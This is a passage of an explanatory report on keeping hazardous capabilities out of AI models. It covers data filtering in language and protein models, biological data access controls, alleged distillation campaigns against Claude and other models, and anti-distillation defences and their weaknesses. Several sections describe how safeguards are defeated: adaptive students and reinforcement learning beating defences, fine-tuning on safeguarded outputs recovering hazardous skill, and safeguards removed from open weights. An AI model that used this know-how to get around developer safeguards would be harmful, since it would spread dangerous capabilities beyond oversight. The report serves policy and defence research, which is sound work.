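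One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that the post left out important details, such as how carefully Anthropic had built its filter and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. They suggested training one filtered model for the general public, then adding the missing material to a copy for registered scientists. The criticism is fair because the post gave no figures, though Chen and colleagues' modest result does fit the employee's account of narrow filters.

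Anthropic has since described filtering training data as "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. The company has also explored keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parameters, which would let it offer different versions of a model to different users.

Developers may also be reluctant to filter out data because, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) points out, larger models generally benefit from having more of it. The paper is about filtering for quality, not danger, but either kind of filtering would hurt a developer that is short of good text.

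### Viral sequences left out of biological models

Some biological models take gene or protein sequences as input instead of ordinary text. A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to predict missing letters. Researchers can use it to estimate how a mutation would affect the protein. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), these models don't represent a user's intentions and can't refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

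Developers have mostly chosen to filter training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its open version's training data. That version became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but lost little ability on other proteins.

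Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models with the established ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the training entries. Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of entries.

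They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. The score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when a filter removed all viral proteins from the training data. Filtering therefore removed most of the benefit of larger models for viral proteins. On other proteins, the filtered models gained as much from their greater size as the unfiltered ones.

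The loss varied widely between virus families. At the largest model size, the researchers could be confident of a loss only for retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins best, so filtering could remove more ability there than in other families. Where even an unfiltered model does badly, a small loss is weak evidence about whether filtering would keep the ability out of a better model. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes comparisons between sizes less certain.

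When a filter removed only some viruses from the training data, the model lost capability mostly on the families removed. This supports an assumption behind Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for graded access, that a model's abilities depend closely on the particular data it has seen. It also means that a narrow restriction leaves the model capable on any family that nobody thought to restrict.

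Maiwald and colleagues also found that the excluded ability could be restored later with modest resources. They conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on the data or the models.

### Restricting data that few people have

Most of the sequences in these experiments are in public databases. The case for restricting data is stronger when only a few laboratories have it, as with new measurements of how particular changes affect a virus's behaviour. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

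The five data levels described earlier are aimed mainly at such new data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for data controls in *Science*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, following a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Axios compares the idea to how health records are handled, with only a narrow band of data protected.

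The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would control access to the tools rather than the data. It would sort tools by risk and check the legitimacy of people who want to use the riskier ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats tool controls and data controls as complementary. Data controls can't protect against a dangerous model that is already public, and controls on a tool do little if anyone can download the data and build another.

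*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that developers remove one category of content from the training data and refuse all questions about it, except from people checking the filter. Verified scientists could still get another category, under the oversight of their institutions. Systems for verifying scientists through their institutions already exist in related fields, but nobody has used them widely for AI and biosecurity.

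The main objection is that the controls could hinder research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), which praises both frameworks, asks how the data levels would have worked early in the pandemic. This matters because the proposed rules apply to new data, which is the most useful kind in an outbreak. Much would depend on how quickly data providers could approve users in an emergency. The US government is also pushing in the other direction. Its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to speed up discoveries by training AI systems on massive scientific datasets.

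A second objection is that much of the relevant data is already public. This is a strong reason to doubt that restrictions can undo what models can already learn, but a weaker argument against restricting new measurements if they add information that models can't infer from the public data. Maiwald and colleagues' results give some evidence that new measurements do add such information, but only for prediction tasks with one kind of protein model.

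### What if the missing knowledge comes from another model?

Nearly all the relearning tests train the filtered model on original material about the missing subject, such as research papers or sequences. They don't test what happens when an attacker instead trains it on text from another model that already knows the subject.

Learning from a teacher model could be easier than learning from papers. A teacher can explain a subject step by step, and in an experiment described earlier, questions written and answered by larger models greatly improved a small student's science score. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted training on 300 million tokens of scientific papers, but a good teacher may need to write less text than this result suggests.

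Learning a subject from a teacher model could also be harder than learning it from real papers. The teacher may refuse to discuss the subject, or make mistakes that the student then learns. Experts have usually done some checking of real papers, but the student can't identify its teacher's false answers. Generating more text also doesn't help with a rare fact that the teacher never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the excluded subject so that their contents were false, then trained filtered models on the false versions. They hoped the misinformation would make the real knowledge even harder to learn. The training gave little extra protection and often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. This suggests that text can improve a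 filtered model's test scores even when the facts in it are wrong, but it isn't good evidence that a teacher can pass on true hazardous knowledge.

Refusals may not fully protect a teacher's knowledge either. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the open model's capability gap in a hazardous domain. None of the filtering tests described here shows how much a student with filtered training data would gain from such fine-tuning.

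Researchers could study this safely with medicine, using filtered models like Rathi and Radford's as students. One student would train on real medical papers, and another on the same number of tokens of medical text from a teacher that knows medicine. A third would train only on that teacher's answers about related subjects, such as general biology, while a control would train on answers to the same questions from a teacher that had never learned medicine. If the third student did better than the control on medical questions, the first teacher's medical knowledge must have affected its answers about other subjects.

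The third student is the most informative because it resembles the student that learned to recognise 3s from a teacher's labels on other digits. Medicine and biology share many ideas, just as handwritten digits share strokes. Transfer through completely unrelated text seems much less likely, because a filtered student and an unfiltered teacher would have been pre-trained separately, and subliminal learning was usually weak between models that shared only their starting parameters.

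### Facts, skills and hands-on know-how

Withholding data should work best for isolated facts. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary name or measurement from general principles, so a model that has never encountered it will usually get it wrong.

A filter is more likely to keep a fact out of the training data if few documents contain it. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the relevant documents, as the *Deep Ignorance* word list did in testing, and misses the rest at random. If only five documents contain the fact, there is a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that the filter catches all of them. If 1,000 documents contain it, about 20 will get through. Real filters are more likely to miss documents with unusual wording or in other languages, but rare facts are still easier to keep out.

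Facts are easy to pass on. Once any accessible model or website contains a fact, someone can put it in a single sentence in the prompt of a model trained without it. Withholding data can therefore keep a fact out of reach only while everyone who has it, including anyone who has trained a model on it, restricts access to it. This is most plausible for unpublished laboratory measurements.

Skills are harder to withhold than facts because models learn them from many harmless sources. A model can learn from chemistry lessons, engineering manuals and computer code how to plan an experiment or find an error in a calculation. A filter that removed all these sources would ruin the model for ordinary use. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could still read and apply a paper on the excluded subject, a general skill that a narrow filter leaves in place. Distillation also transfers skills fairly well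 when the student model already has some of the component skills. Filtering may delay a skill that depends on specialised facts, but the delay will probably shrink as models get better at general reasoning.

Much laboratory work depends on hands-on judgement, like a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. People mostly learn this by practice and write little of it down, so a text filter has little of it to remove, and a copier can't get it from a teacher model that never learned it. WMDP includes some questions about such tacit knowledge, but a multiple-choice test can only cover the part that somebody has put into words.

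A person's know-how therefore limits what they can do with a model's advice, whether or not the developer filtered the training data. That could change if laboratories documented their work in detail, for example with video and notes on failed attempts, and developers trained models on those records. Restricting the records would then protect know-how that today's public text mostly lacks.

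## Whether limiting access to a model prevents copying

A developer can filter its own training data, but a capability will still spread if people can copy it from another developer's model. The companies with the strongest models try to prevent copying by keeping the parameters on their own servers and selling only the answers. Since early 2026, several of them and the US government have accused Chinese companies of training on large numbers of those answers.

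### The campaigns and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. The US think tank SCSP, which compiled these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), points out that they are Anthropic's own counts, which nobody has independently verified.

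In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. But those two teachers came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

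DeepSeek's researchers rebutted earlier allegations in 2025, and China's government has replied to the newer ones. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China's progress came from "technological self-reliance and strength", according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique commonly used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

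Both sides agree that distillation itself is ordinary. The US agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique" but object to unauthorised access and to the scale of the distillation.

### How much of the progress came from distillation

The US agencies say distillation has greatly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looks at several cases in which distillation helped produce a good model with less data or fewer parameters. It concludes that distillation might let a company get close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation cut the computing a company needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage in spending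 would in effect shrink to a factor of two and a half.

The saving can be much larger for a single skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, their scores on a set of competition maths problems rose as much as if the computing power used in pre-training had been multiplied by a hundred or more. Broad knowledge was harder to transfer to a small model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the maths problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Someone who wants one narrow capability may therefore gain more from distillation than a company trying to match a leading model at everything.

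In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model, had about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert calls negligible, could contain up to 3.75 billion tokens at the same rate, close to the 4 billion or so that Epoch AI says are enough to distil R1. The effect of these exchanges would depend on their content, and some were only grading tasks or rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions.

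Other researchers argue that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a company can't buy them from a competitor. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives this process a better start. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that this start isn't essential, although training was less efficient without it. The essay also argues that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write similar material, and that they distil mainly because distilling is cheaper.

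Distillation can still matter a great deal as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained several small models on the same maths questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or both. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of any success in a hundred attempts is only 1%, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. If distillation raises the chance for a single attempt to 2%, the chance for a hundred is 87%. In the experiments, distillation raised pass@k at high k, which gave reinforcement learning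 more successes to build on. The importance of reinforcement learning is therefore a weak reason to think distillation doesn't matter, at least for problems the student can hardly ever solve.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) describes a similar role for distillation, but Lambert thinks its contribution is shrinking as companies do more reinforcement learning. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert disagrees and thinks there was too little time for Fable 5 to have had an effect, since Anthropic published its report on Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16.

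Benchmark scores can't settle whether limiting access prevents copying. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, although several of the alleged distillation campaigns were under way by then. SCSP accepts that convergence doesn't establish causation and that Chinese engineers made real advances of their own. The evidence suggests that distillation saves a company time and money but can't replace its own computing power and engineering, so cutting off distillation would probably delay a capable company more than stop it.

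### Giving the copier less to learn from

Companies can make copying harder by returning less information with each answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many have stopped returning logits or restricted them. Without logits, the copier has no soft labels and must work from text. Honest users also lose a convenient way to check how confident the model was. Withholding logits should do most to prevent transfer through unrelated outputs, which usually needed the probabilities. It does much less to protect skills such as maths, because the teacher's written solutions contain the reasoning.

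The next step is to hide that reasoning, as the services for Claude, GPT and Gemini do. They return a summary and keep the full version private, which makes mistakes harder for users to find. Javaheri and colleagues compared students that had only the summaries and answers to work from with students trained on the full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did about equally well on difficult maths problems. The students were small and the tests covered only maths, but the finding illustrates how an explanation detailed enough to help a customer is often detailed enough to help a student model.

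A third approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it worse to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher chooses each token. Its chance of choosing token i becomes proportional to

exp[(ln pᵢ)/T + λΔᵢ]

where pᵢ is the teacher's usual probability and T is the temperature. Δᵢ estimates how much training on that token would harm a small stand-in for the copier's student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.52, so the teacher now slightly prefers the less instructive token.

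In one set of tests, a teacher model could keep 70% accuracy while its reasoning left student models trained on it worse than if they had never been distilled. Simply making the teacher's output more random harmed students this much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%.

The protection is much weaker against a copier who adapts. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary student models with selective ones, which gave more weight to the answers they could learn most from. They also tested a defence of their own that needs less computation, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model. These are the results on school maths problems.

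| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the selective student, antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy about as much as the copier's. Honest users would also wait longer for worse answers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered reasoning is often ungrammatical, with nonsense words and repeated phrases.

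Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at settings that reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two milder settings, students trained further with reinforcement learning almost matched a student of the undefended teacher. Only the harshest setting still held students back after this training, but no company could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance.

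Other methods rewrite the reasoning after the model has settled on its answer, so the answer stays correct. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning much less useful to a reader, and *Answer-then-Edit* notes that stronger protection often makes the text less natural. Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether such a defence works requires specifying how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts are available, and what the service lets users send and see. In their tests, small changes to these assumptions could change whether a defence appeared to work.

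### Detecting and refusing the copier

A company can try to cut off the accounts that are collecting its model's answers, instead of weakening every answer. Tens of thousands of similar requests for coding help from coordinated accounts may look suspicious even if each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, shares information with other companies, and has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups.

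The harm to honest users depends on how often the detector makes mistakes. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. With those error rates, more than nine in ten of the people receiving altered answers would be honest customers, who might not notice that the answers had become less reliable.

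Detection may also come too late, since the copier keeps every answer already collected. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems mostly identify copying campaigns after the fact, although Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Javaheri and colleagues still consider patterns across many queries the most promising sign to look for, because they expect defences that work on one answer at a time to fail.

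They make an exception for defences limited to a dangerous subject. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block cybersecurity questions and reportedly defeated one company's attempt to distil the model's cyber skills. Refusing a narrow range of questions inconveniences far fewer customers than degrading every answer. This is probably the most useful access control for hazardous knowledge, although Kaunismaa and colleagues found that answers to harmless questions can still improve a student model's hazardous capabilities.

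### Once the parameters are public

None of these defences protects an open-weight model, because they all depend on the developer running it. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model privately, read every logit and all of the reasoning, sample tokens normally, and generate unlimited text without an account that could be closed. A developer could train a defence into the parameters before releasing them, but someone who downloads them could try to remove it with further training.

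Open-weight models also give copiers a lawful alternative to closed services. Thinking Machines, a US company, used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* (2026). Lambert writes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a copier may lose little by using an open one. If a company distils a closed model into an open-weight student, other people can copy what the student learned without querying the original, even if the closed model's owner later restricts access to it.

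### The law in late 2026

US law gives developers a stronger claim against false accounts than against distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that copyright doesn't fit, because distillation doesn't copy a model's code and the law doesn't treat an AI system as an author. Patents don't fit either. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but any customer can obtain a model's ordinary answers. Distillation often breaks a company's terms of service, but that alone generally doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, though using false identities to regain access after being blocked might.

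Sokhansanj's view of trade secrets is based partly on the lack of evidence, as of July 2026, that copiers had obtained complete hidden reasoning. In September, the US agencies listed extracting reasoning among the companies' methods, and Javaheri and colleagues reported recovering full reasoning from two commercial models. A developer could now make a stronger trade-secret argument, at least about reasoning it had tried to hide.

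The defence that everyone distils also has some support in the US. Elon Musk testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and that his company xAI had done so to some extent with OpenAI's models. This makes it hard to treat distillation itself as theft, but it doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts.

The political response has moved faster than the law. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill proposing sanctions. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to Tech Edition's *US escalates AI theft claims against Chinese developers* (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls for export restrictions on the companies, followed by financial sanctions if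 they continue, because even with technical defences in place they have much to gain and little to lose. Sokhansanj recommends that the government first study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and warns that broad new rights over model outputs would mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

A copied model can be more dangerous than the original if it gains the abilities without the restrictions. Anthropic claims that copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and Savani and colleagues similarly observed that students often don't inherit a teacher's resistance to misuse. Some safeguards can't pass through distillation at all. For example, a separate program that checks requests on the company's servers is not part of the teacher, so a student can't learn it from the teacher's answers.

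A student model can learn to refuse requests if its training text includes enough refusals. Someone who collects answers about coding will get few refusals and can delete them. The student's owner could add new safeguards, but if the owner then releases the parameters, other people can remove those safeguards with further training. Nobody has published how many of Claude's safeguards survived in the models that Anthropic says were distilled from it, so the claim that such models lose safeguards rests on general evidence about distillation rather than on tests of those models.
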